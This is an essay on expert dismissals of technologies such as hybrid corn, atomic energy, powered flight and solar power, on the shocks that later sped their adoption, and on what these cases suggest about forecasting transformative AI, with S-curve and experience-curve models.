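# Dismissed technologies that became dominant after a shock, and what they suggest about forecasting transformative AI

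## What is being compared, and how adoption is measured

Some technologies that specialists had judged unworkable, too expensive or marginal have spread within a few years of a war, a pandemic or a price rise. Military drones are a recent case. In April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Why drones have not revolutionized war* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) concluded from fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh that drones are vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and do not revolutionize war by themselves. In September 2026, drones caused about 70% of the Russian losses counted by Ukraine's General Staff, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

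Such cases interest people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because, if experts have missed fast rises before, they may be missing another. It is hard to know whether we can learn anything from past surprises about how abruptly AI might spread, in large part because the terms are unclear.

### Terms

A *dismissal* is a recorded judgement by experts, incumbents or official forecasters that a technology would not work, would not pay or would stay marginal. A *shock* is a sudden outside change, such as a war, a pandemic, a price rise or a new policy, that alters what a technology is worth or who may use it. *Adoption* is a technology's share of possible users, uses or output, and it can lag far behind the technology's capabilities.

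*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* stresses that the term refers to AI's effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" refers to an ability.

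Readers tend to picture transformative AI as a much smaller change than the term is meant to describe. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them more than the Black Death or the two world wars. He also allows that AI's impact could be more or less locked in by some date without having happened yet, so forecasting when such AI arrives is different from forecasting when life changes.

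Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found existing definitions of transformative AI ambiguous and proposed separate levels of change in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed one domain, war and diplomacy, while electricity spread through the whole economy. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reached the top level by changing the nature of civilisation. None of the dismissed technologies that forecasters cite from the past century comes near that level, so their histories are much more relevant to when and how AI spreads than to how much it changes.

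### Three meanings of "rapid", and three kinds of doubt

"Rapid progress" can refer to a technology's capability (what it can do), its cost per unit, or its adoption. These can change at very different rates, as they did with hybrid corn. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines of corn. The resulting plants yield more than ordinary corn, but seed saved from them does badly, so farmers have to buy new seed every year.

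The capability arrived in 1918, when Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, found a method of crossing that made hybrid corn seed practical to produce. The price then fell from $52 a bushel in 1924 to around $6 in the early 1930s, according to *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (Sutch, 2011). Adoption came last. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which became the model for statistical work on how technologies spread, reports that hybrids went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. The price rose during this surge. Pioneer, the leading seed company, went from selling 16,525 bushels at $6.58 each to selling 40,586 bushels at $9.96 each for the 1937 crop a few years later.

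Doubts about hybrid corn also came in three kinds, and they deserve separate treatment because people can be wrong about them in different ways.

Hybrid corn was at first dismissed as unworkable. In 1908 two breeders, George Shull and Edward East, published crosses of inbred lines that outperformed ordinary corn, but the inbred parents produced so little seed that commercial production looked hopeless. Jones's method solved this problem.

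By Sutch's figures for the early 1930s, a farmer who refused hybrid corn seed in 1932 was right, because it would not pay for itself. A bushel of seed cost $6 and planted three acres, or $2 an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel, so a hybrid had to yield more than six extra bushels an acre to cover its cost, and field trials suggested a gain of four to six.

*Nobody will use it.* Many farmers took pride in selecting seed from their own crop and didn't want to depend on a salesman every spring.

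A shock affects the three claims differently. A drought or a price rise can make "it will not pay" false within a season, and can push people into trying something they would never have chosen. It cannot by itself make a device work, although it can bring in money for the research that will. Someone who calls a workable device impossible is wrong, but someone who calls it unprofitable may be right at the time, even if conditions change three years later. Counting both as expert failure makes experts look worse than they were.

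### The S-curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On a graph this makes an S, and the standard formula for it is the logistic function:

a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is adoption in year t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, r is the growth rate, and t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. The yearly gain, r × a × (1 − a/K), depends on how many people already use the technology and how far adoption is from the ceiling. While a is small compared with K, adoption grows by a nearly constant percentage each year.

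Write p for a/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Solving the formula for time gives

t − t0 = (1/r) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is −2.2/r at p = 10% and +2.2/r at p = 90%, so adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90%. The right-hand side is −4.6/r at p = 1% and zero at p = 50%, so rising from 1% to 50% takes about 4.6/r years, and for most of that time adoption is at levels few people would notice.

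Iowa's corn supplies real numbers. Griliches estimated a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 1.02 a year and a 10% point about 4.3 years before 1940. The midpoint then falls late in 1937, and the curve runs as follows:

| Year | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Iowa corn acreage, fitted | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 55% | 77% | 90% |

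The share rose by less than five percentage points between 1933 and 1935 and by more than sixty between 1936 and 1939. r was constant throughout, though the change would have looked sudden to an observer. Proportional growth was fastest at the beginning, when the share nearly tripled in a year. The curve fits very well. Griliches estimated it using only observations between about 5% and 95% of the ceiling, and it still gives the 0.7% and 99.5% that Sutch quotes for 1933 and 1943.

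The measured length of adoption also depends on the area chosen. In Georgia, Griliches found a growth rate of 0.50, a ceiling of 80% and a 10% point around 1948. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes nearly nine years, compared with a little over four in Iowa. Across the United States, hybrids covered 0.1% of the corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region, so adoption began at different times and took longer nationally than within individual regions.

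Forecasting with the curve is much harder than describing past adoption with it. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023), which fits logistic curves to patent counts, warns that estimates of K can be very unstable for a young technology. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) states that where one technology is replacing another, no one can determine the timescale until the data run past the midpoint. Early on, the formula is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − t0)), so halving K and making t0 earlier by 0.69/r years barely changes the path. In 1934 an observer in Iowa could not have told a technology that would reach every field from one that would reach half of them with a midpoint eight months earlier, because both curves were at about 2%. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also identifies biases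 in the standard methods of estimation. Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, a little more sophisticated than an average.

As a summary, it can also hide a shock. In 1936 a severe drought hit the western Corn Belt, and hybrid corn survived it far better than ordinary corn. Griliches explained the pattern of adoption by how profitable the new seed was in each place, without relying on the drought. Sutch argues that the drought was decisive because it gave farmers a reason to buy seed that was not profitable in normal years, and the seed companies used the proceeds to breed varieties that were.

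Sutch's evidence supports a modest effect. Iowa's share rose by 21 points in 1937, compared with about 17 on the smooth curve. Across 44 farming districts, those that lost more of their 1936 crop reached 40% adoption earlier, but by his estimates a loss 50 percentage points larger brought the date forward by only about nine months. The true effect may be larger, because Sutch could not find the original district figures and used Griliches's fitted curves, which would smooth out the kind of jump he was looking for. The US Department of Agriculture, under a secretary who had founded Pioneer, was also promoting hybrid seed heavily that same year, and Sutch concedes that he cannot separate the two effects. Timing alone therefore does not establish that a shock caused adoption to rise. Comparing places the shock hit hard with places it spared provides better evidence.

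### Which cases count

A historical case is useful for the comparison with AI if it meets three conditions. Somebody with standing must have dismissed the technology on the record, because almost anything looks underrated in hindsight. The shock must have a date, or any later rise can pass for its effect. And there must be a measured rise in use, since publicity and impressive prototypes are not adoption. The main candidates are these:

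| Technology | Who doubted it | Shock | Years from shock to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn (Iowa) | Breeders, over producing the seed; farmers, over price and habit | Drought, 1936 | About 2, to half the corn acreage |
| Penicillin | Its discoverer, who saw mainly a surface antiseptic; drug firms, over yields | Second World War | About 3 from US entry, to mass supply |
| Synthetic rubber (US) | Officials and manufacturers, over cost | Loss of Asian plantations, 1942 | About 2, to most US rubber use |
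| mRNA vaccines | Grant reviewers and drug companies | Covid-19, 2020 | Under 2, to most US and EU doses |
| Solar power | Official energy forecasters | Subsidies from the 2000s; fuel prices in 2022 | Over 20, to largest installed capacity |
| Drones (Ukraine) | Security scholars | Russian invasion, 2022 | Under 4, to most casualties |
| Digital payments (India) | Merchants who kept to cash | Withdrawal of banknotes, 2016 | A jump within months, dominance later |
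| Remote work (US) | Employers, over productivity | Covid-19, 2020 | Under 1, then back below half of workdays |

The last column uses several measures of adoption, and the choice of measure can determine whether a technology counts as dominant. Solar power had the largest installed capacity of any electricity source in 2025, about 2,800 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). But panels generate nothing at night, and solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to figures from the same review reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). It is easier to show that solar was dismissed. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA kept projecting that yearly installations would stay flat while they were growing fast.

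Drones are difficult to classify as a dismissed technology. In January 2026, Latvia's security service attributed 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides in Ukraine to drones, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*, but it also judged that drones make a strategic breakthrough less likely. Calcara and colleagues had denied that drones favour the attacker, and a war in which neither side can break through does little to refute them. War on the Rocks' *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) still rejected the word "revolution" two years into the fighting. However, the casualty figures do contradict the broader expectation that drones would remain a supporting weapon.

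Two other rows meet the conditions only loosely. Solar power's costs fell over a long period and several policies supported it, but there was no single date on which the terms changed. Doubts about digital payments showed more in merchants' habits than in experts' forecasts.

### Base rates and selection bias

A *base rate* is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, including forgotten ones. Suppose experts dismissed a thousand technologies over a century, and ten of these became dominant after a crisis. A historian who studied only those ten would find the experts wrong every time, but the base rate of such reversals would be one in a hundred. That rate is more useful for forecasting whether the next dismissed technology will become dominant.

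Drawing a general lesson from the ten cases is *selection bias*, the error of generalising from cases picked because they fit. People who object that AI forecasters cherry-pick their examples are accusing them of this error. The three conditions above don't remove the bias, and the third guarantees it by admitting only technologies whose use went up. Cases chosen this way can show how a dismissed technology comes to dominate and how long its rise lasts once it has begun, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to include crises that produced no lasting winner, and to count technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

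Hybrid corn might easily have been one of the forgotten technologies. Sutch thinks it could have failed in the Depression without the droughts, the government's backing and the seed companies' continued research. Griliches would then have lacked the data to fit its adoption curve.

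## Experts who said it could not be done: the cases AI forecasters cite

People arguing about how far off advanced AI is often cite three remarks. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power moonshine. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, cited them in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord later cited them in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival. Aird (2020) replies to both men in *Failures in technology forecasting* and adds that the computer scientist Stuart Russell drew on the same small set of cases.

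### Rutherford and Szilard, 1933

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, spoke at the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but his exact words are uncertain. The next day, *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine" (reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of what scientists expected from the atom, gives a more careful version, in which Rutherford spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. That qualification did not spread widely. In New Zealand, where he was born, the *Otago Daily Times* ran the news under the words "A theory exploded" (*SPLITTING OF THE ATOM*, 1933).

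The arithmetic supported Rutherford. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. With protons of a million electronvolts each, the accelerator therefore used roughly six million times as much energy as the splitting released. Europhysics News (2011) accepts that he was right about any single reaction of this kind, and that only a chain reaction changes the result.

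Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that it set him pondering as he walked, and that the answer came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, in a large enough mass one split would lead to two, two to four, and so on. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech.

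Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A wrong published value for the mass of helium led him to favor beryllium. He wanted to test all 92 elements but could not raise the £2,000 he needed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent it held for him, because he could not make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which was the first evidence of fission.

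In *Leo Szilard*, Bernstein counts five years from Szilard's idea of a chain reaction to the discovery of fission, nine to the first reactor and twelve to the bomb. But Rutherford was talking about a source of power, and no reactor generated electricity until 1951, eighteen years after his speech.

### Fermi, 1939

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 and wanted physicists to keep any work on a chain reaction from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise this with Fermi. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. Fermi said "10 per cent", and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

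The story comes from Szilard, who recorded it on tape some twenty years later. On 3 March 1939, about a month after the conversation in which Fermi said "Nuts!", Szilard and a colleague saw the neutrons. Fermi, who had thought of the possibility independently and was already setting up his own experiment, soon saw them too. The first reactor ran under Fermi's direction on 2 December 1942, less than four years after the conversation.

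By Szilard's account, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing. They disagreed at least as much about how to respond to a 10% chance as about its size.

### Wright, 1901

The Wrights' 1901 glider was the largest anyone had flown, and it performed worse than their first. It nosed into the ground, and the brothers went home to Ohio almost ready to give up. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away. Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* includes the end of that speech, where he says he has since "avoided all predictions". But in a January 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of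 flight independently.

The brothers flew on 17 December 1903, a little over two years after the remark.

### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky's essay opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but one with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and that an alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He thinks people who plan to start work on AI safety once artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close are counting on such an alarm.

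Eliezer Yudkowsky gives several reasons why no clear warning will come before AGI. Someone who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that state of mind feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, and nearly everyone else knows less. When Fermi's reactor started up in Chicago, physicists outside the project probably still thought such a thing was decades off. Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now, although whoever succeeds will have better ones. Finally, he suspects that many confident claims that AGI is distant rest on no model of progress. At one conference, he asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

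If he is right, no evidence short of a working AGI will persuade everybody. He does not conclude that AGI is near. People also said "fifty years" when a technology really was fifty years away, so that forecast is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

The history by Badash and colleagues is a better test of this than the three famous remarks, because it collects hopeful forecasts as well as gloomy ones. The hopeful ones began far too early. In 1903 the press was claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would travel to the moon before they released useful amounts of atomic energy. Einstein was dismissive in 1934. In January 1936, less than three years before the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Yet Frédéric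 Joliot-Curie had predicted explosive chain reactions at the Nobel ceremonies weeks earlier, and in 1934 Lev Landau had described the reaction to look for, one that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. Neither camp grew more confident as the discovery approached, and Szilard, who had searched longest, gave up in the month it was made.

The events that followed fit the essay less well. Fission was public news, and physicists recognised almost at once that it might unlock the atom's energy. By 1939 the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. This was something close to an alarm about whether a bomb could be built, but not about when. Most nuclear physicists assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

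### Aird's objections

Michael Aird, who wrote his reply while working with the research group Convergence Analysis, agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude but doubts that their examples support those conclusions as clearly as they imply.

Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech. The speech provoked the idea, as Ord says in a footnote, and Aird thinks this makes the timing less surprising. A reader replied to Aird's post that if an expert's dismissal can prompt the idea that proves it wrong, this shows how unpredictable technology is, and Aird accepted that this was a fair point.

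Rutherford may also have been hiding what he believed. The historian John Jenkin argues that he played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Ord replies that even then, the public could not trust what a leading authority told it. Aird would limit that lesson to subjects on which experts have a motive to conceal their views. Some evidence supports Jenkin. Around 1930 Rutherford told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities". But he had privately assured an old friend that he slept soundly, because if atoms could disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Badash and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that he made the moonshine remark out of irritation with wild speculation.

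Aird points out that things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single forecast cannot show whether Fermi was badly wrong or well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the things he called 10% likely came true. Other readers objected that the listener is misled either way, because if experts who privately give AGI a 10% chance call it "remote", nobody can learn from them that it may be close. Aird suggests asking for a number, as Rabi did, which works only if experts are willing to give one.

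Wilbur Wright's "forecast" was a private remark that he made public seven years later, when his success had made it a good story. Aird suggests that he may have invented it, misremembered it or been venting. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* strengthens the case for faulty memory, since it says that Wilbur predicted flight would not come "within our lifetime" and that Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three versions express despair, but they aren't much use as evidence of how likely Wilbur thought flight was.

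Yudkowsky's remaining example is that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird attributes this to secrecy. Harry Truman did not hear of the bomb project while he was vice-president, and most people working on it did not know its purpose. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had programmes too, so more people expected a bomb than the essay suggests, though still very few. Aird thought in 2020 that AI research was far more open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a survey of sudden jumps in technological progress, replied that what matters is how open it will be when the decisive advances come, and that OpenAI was already becoming less open.

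### What four picked examples can prove

Even if every anecdote were sound, somebody chose them, and Aird uses Bayes' rule to show how much that matters. The rule says that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable the evidence is under each. Suppose one hypothesis is that experts' forecasts about technology are right 99% of the time, and the other is that they are right 1% of the time. The probability that four forecasts drawn at random would all fail is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, under the first hypothesis and 0.99⁴, or 96%, under the second. Four such failures would therefore be overwhelming evidence for the second hypothesis. But these four were found by people looking for failures, who would very probably have found four under either hypothesis, so the odds hardly change.

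How much four failed forecasts should lower our confidence in experts depends on how many forecasts were searched to find them. Among 1,000 independent forecasts that each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least four failures is about 99%. Among 100 such forecasts it is about 2%, so four failures would be strong evidence that experts are wrong more than 1% of the time.

Kokotajlo defends the anecdotes by considering how many technologies have been as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb. If there have been only about 100, then at least 2% of them surprised almost the whole world, and a forecaster should give the next one at least that chance of doing the same. If the two belong in the top 20, the figure is at least 10%. These are minimums because he did not check how surprising the other technologies were. He admits that he has no principled way to rank importance.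 The figures also rest on only two technologies, since the anecdotes about Rutherford, Fermi and Hiroshima all concern the atomic bomb. He suggested checking how many of the jumps in the survey he had worked on had surprised people at the time, which would give a less biased sample.

Aird wonders whether writers keep citing these unclear cases because clear ones are hard to find, but thinks it more likely that they copied one another. Another reader worried that a critic who throws out every flawed case will never find an expert at fault, because almost any failed prediction from the last century has some flaw that would excuse it.

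Ord says that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical about a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it". A few real cases in which such denials proved wrong are enough to support this, but they cannot show how often experts are wrong, and they give no reason to expect AGI in any particular decade.

### When pessimism was reasonable

Some wrong forecasts were sensible when people made them. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, a blog post that predates the fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky proposes a strict test for such forecasts. The case for the technology must have been weaker than the case against it, given what was known at the time and after working through the arguments on both sides. His model case is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about sixty million years old. Kelvin worked carefully from several sources and was wrong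 because of physics that nobody yet knew.

Yudkowsky concedes there that Fermi's 10% estimate may have been fair. Every route to a nuclear weapon, including the one through plutonium, may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. If so, the bomb was very nearly impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, is harsher. It asks what physical argument Fermi could have had, and dismisses one proposed defence, that the Earth would already have exploded if a chain reaction were possible, as an excuse invented later. But Rutherford told his friend something close to this, so physicists did reason that way at the time, though nothing shows that Fermi did.

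Rutherford's dismissal was justified for accelerators but not for atomic power in general. His laboratory had discovered the neutron in 1932, and the *Nature* report of his talk predicted that the neutron would prove a powerful weapon of research. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes how pessimists make this error by showing that one route to a technology is blocked, when only one of many routes has to work. Still, nobody in 1933 could name an element that gave off spare neutrons, so it was fair to say that nobody knew how to produce atomic power, but calling the idea "moonshine" went well beyond that.

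Wright had data to support his pessimism, because the glider did not perform as he had calculated. The main error was in a constant that engineers had relied on to compute lift for almost 150 years. The brothers built a wind tunnel that autumn, tested dozens of model wings and found the error by mid-December. Szilard's test for neutrons took one afternoon once he had borrowed $2,000 to rent radium. Both doubts were reasonable, and both depended on a question that a cheap experiment could answer.

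### Which cases involved a shock

No crisis helped the Wrights. They ran a bicycle business, and what changed between 1901 and 1903 was their own understanding of wings.

The nuclear case involved two kinds of event, a scientific result and a war. Hahn and Strassmann published their findings in January 1939, eight months before the war in Europe began, and within weeks physicists had changed their minds about what was possible. A public result that changes experts' minds without any outside crisis is a *demonstration shock*. The Second World War, which brought the Manhattan Project, helps explain why a bomb followed so quickly, but not why a chain reaction was possible.

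The anecdotes are also about capability and provide almost no evidence about adoption. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, the Wrights had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908, and the press and public still did not know about the machine.

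## Cost curves and price shocks: solar power

Official forecasters wrote solar power off because of its price. The panels were already known to work, having powered the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. A watt of panel capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Over the same decades, coal showed no long-run price trend, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. The fall in solar's price was public and fairly steady, but the forecasters still did not foresee what it would lead to.

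### The experience curve

The *experience curve* relates the cost of a product to how much of it the world has ever made:

c = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, c is the cost of one unit, c0 is the unit cost when cumulative production was Q0, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the fall per doubling, the *learning rate*, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. At that rate, each 20% cut in cost requires as much new production as all earlier production combined. Ten doublings cut cost to 0.8^10, or about 11% of its starting value, but multiply cumulative production by 1,024.

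In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of making aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Economists often call this pattern Wright's law. Koomey puts the historical learning rate for solar panels, meaning the percentage drop in cost per doubling, at 20 to 25%.

The curve relates cost to cumulative production, so forecasting the cost in a given year also requires an estimate of how fast production will grow. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that solar energy grew by 44% a year for thirty years, doubling about every 1.9 years. At a 20% learning rate, cost should fall by about 11% a year. Farmer and Lafond measured a fall of about 10% a year for panels since 1980.

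This agreement doesn't show that production lowers cost. When production grows and cost falls by steady percentages each year, the data fit both the experience curve and a time trend in which production has no effect. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the experience curve on 51 products and technologies and found that the two methods forecast about equally well, for this reason. Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If production drives cost, a price shock that makes people buy solar panels also makes later panels cheaper, but if cost simply falls with time, the shock only gets panels installed sooner. The next section covers wartime orders, which are a better test because armies did not place them in response to falling prices.

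Way and colleagues report that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly flat costs after inflation. Carbon capture, for example, has been in commercial use for fifty years without getting cheaper. Solar is one of the few technologies with a long record of falling costs, and forecasters could see that record by about 1990.

### What the International Energy Agency projected

The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* is a standard source for ministries and investors. In the 2002 to 2010 editions, the agency projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, but the world added about 50 GW. This comparison comes from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?*, published by Unearthed, which belongs to Greenpeace and had a motive to pick bad forecasts. However, DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018)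 also found a large underestimate in total capacity. The agency's 2010 projection implied about 85 GW of solar worldwide by the end of 2017, when the actual total was 402 GW.

Auke Hoekstra, a research engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the pattern famous with a chart. He drew actual yearly installations as a rising line, then added each outlook's projection from its year of publication. Each projection starts higher than the last but runs almost flat, because the agency updated its starting point to match what had been built and then assumed that yearly installations would stop growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth?* (2017) quotes his finding that this had happened "every single time" since 2002. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), he updated the chart a year later and asked whether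 the agency's forecasters ever learn.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland later reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 for the journal *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*. In a summary for pv magazine, they wrote that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of wind and solar were far too low. Even in the 2022 outlook's most ambitious scenario, in which the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, close to the 593 GW the world installed in 2024. The reviewers are not neutral either, since they favour a fully renewable energy system and their own group projects about four times as much solar in 2050 as the agency's highest scenario.

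The agency's short-term forecasts have since become much more accurate. In October 2025 it expected additions of nearly 600 GW for that year, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported, and the total was about 605 GW. But some of its long-term forecasts are flat again. The 2025 outlook projects that additions will stay at around 540 GW a year if current policies continue, close to the agency's figure for 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That could be right this time, because no technology grows exponentially forever.

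### Why the numbers were too low

Koomey attributed the flat lines to how the agency treated policy. Its main scenario at the time held government policy roughly constant, and the agency seems to have assumed that only policy makes people install solar, so the scenario showed no growth without new policies. He found this internally inconsistent, because the policies already in force had produced a decade of fast growth.

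The flat scenario also conflicts with the experience curve. If additions had stayed at 100 GW a year for two decades after 2017, installed capacity would have risen from 400 GW to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, panels would have ended up about 44% cheaper, yet in the flat scenario the lower price doesn't increase annual sales.

Forecasters at the IEA and elsewhere also assumed that solar costs would fall too slowly. Climate researchers use computer models of the economy and the energy system, called integrated assessment models, to work out how the world could meet a temperature target. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams of modellers for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the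 decade, the average projection amounted to a 23% drop in cost, compared with an actual drop of 80%.

Many of these models do contain an experience curve. A model that minimizes total cost with perfect foresight will then build solar faster than any real country could, because early purchases make later ones cheaper. To prevent this, modellers limit the speed of deployment and set a floor below which cost cannot fall. Both limits are guesses, and both reduce the amount of solar the model predicts. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

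The models have improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared their own forecasts with around 570 newer scenarios from 13 models. About 85% of the scenarios still had solar costing more than the paper's median forecast, but most of the gap disappeared after correcting the starting costs, because many modellers had begun from outdated prices.

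Some critics suspect that the agency's projections were too low for political reasons. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the agency reflects its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace's projections were consistently too low as well.

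### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The agency replies that its critics misunderstand the outlook, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". A scenario sets out what would happen under the policies that governments have adopted or announced, so it is not wrong if governments then do more.

Part of the miss fits this defence. The IEA points out in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* that yearly additions rose from under 20 GW in 2010 to 97 GW in 2017, and that China was the driving force. A scenario restricted to announced policies could not have included support that China had not yet announced.

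But new policy can't fully explain the errors, which were consistently large and always in the same direction. If policy changes were the only cause, the errors should have been largest when governments changed course and small otherwise. Unearthed also notes that global policy ambition did not rise tenfold between 2005 and 2010. And the defence does not cover the cost assumptions, which were claims about a technology that anyone could check against its record.

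These outlooks therefore count as a dismissal, although their judgement was correct at first. Solar electricity was not profitable without subsidy in 2002, or for years afterwards. The mistake was to assume this would stay true for decades, as if the price would stop changing.

### Forecasting from the trend

J. Doyne Farmer, François Lafond and their colleagues at Oxford instead ignored the reasons for progress. They asked how accurate forecasts would have been if they had only extended past trends, and how wide the error bars should have been.

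Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and K is the typical size of the noise. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because yearly surprises accumulate. The second grows faster because a small error in the estimated trend causes a larger forecast error the further one extends the trend.

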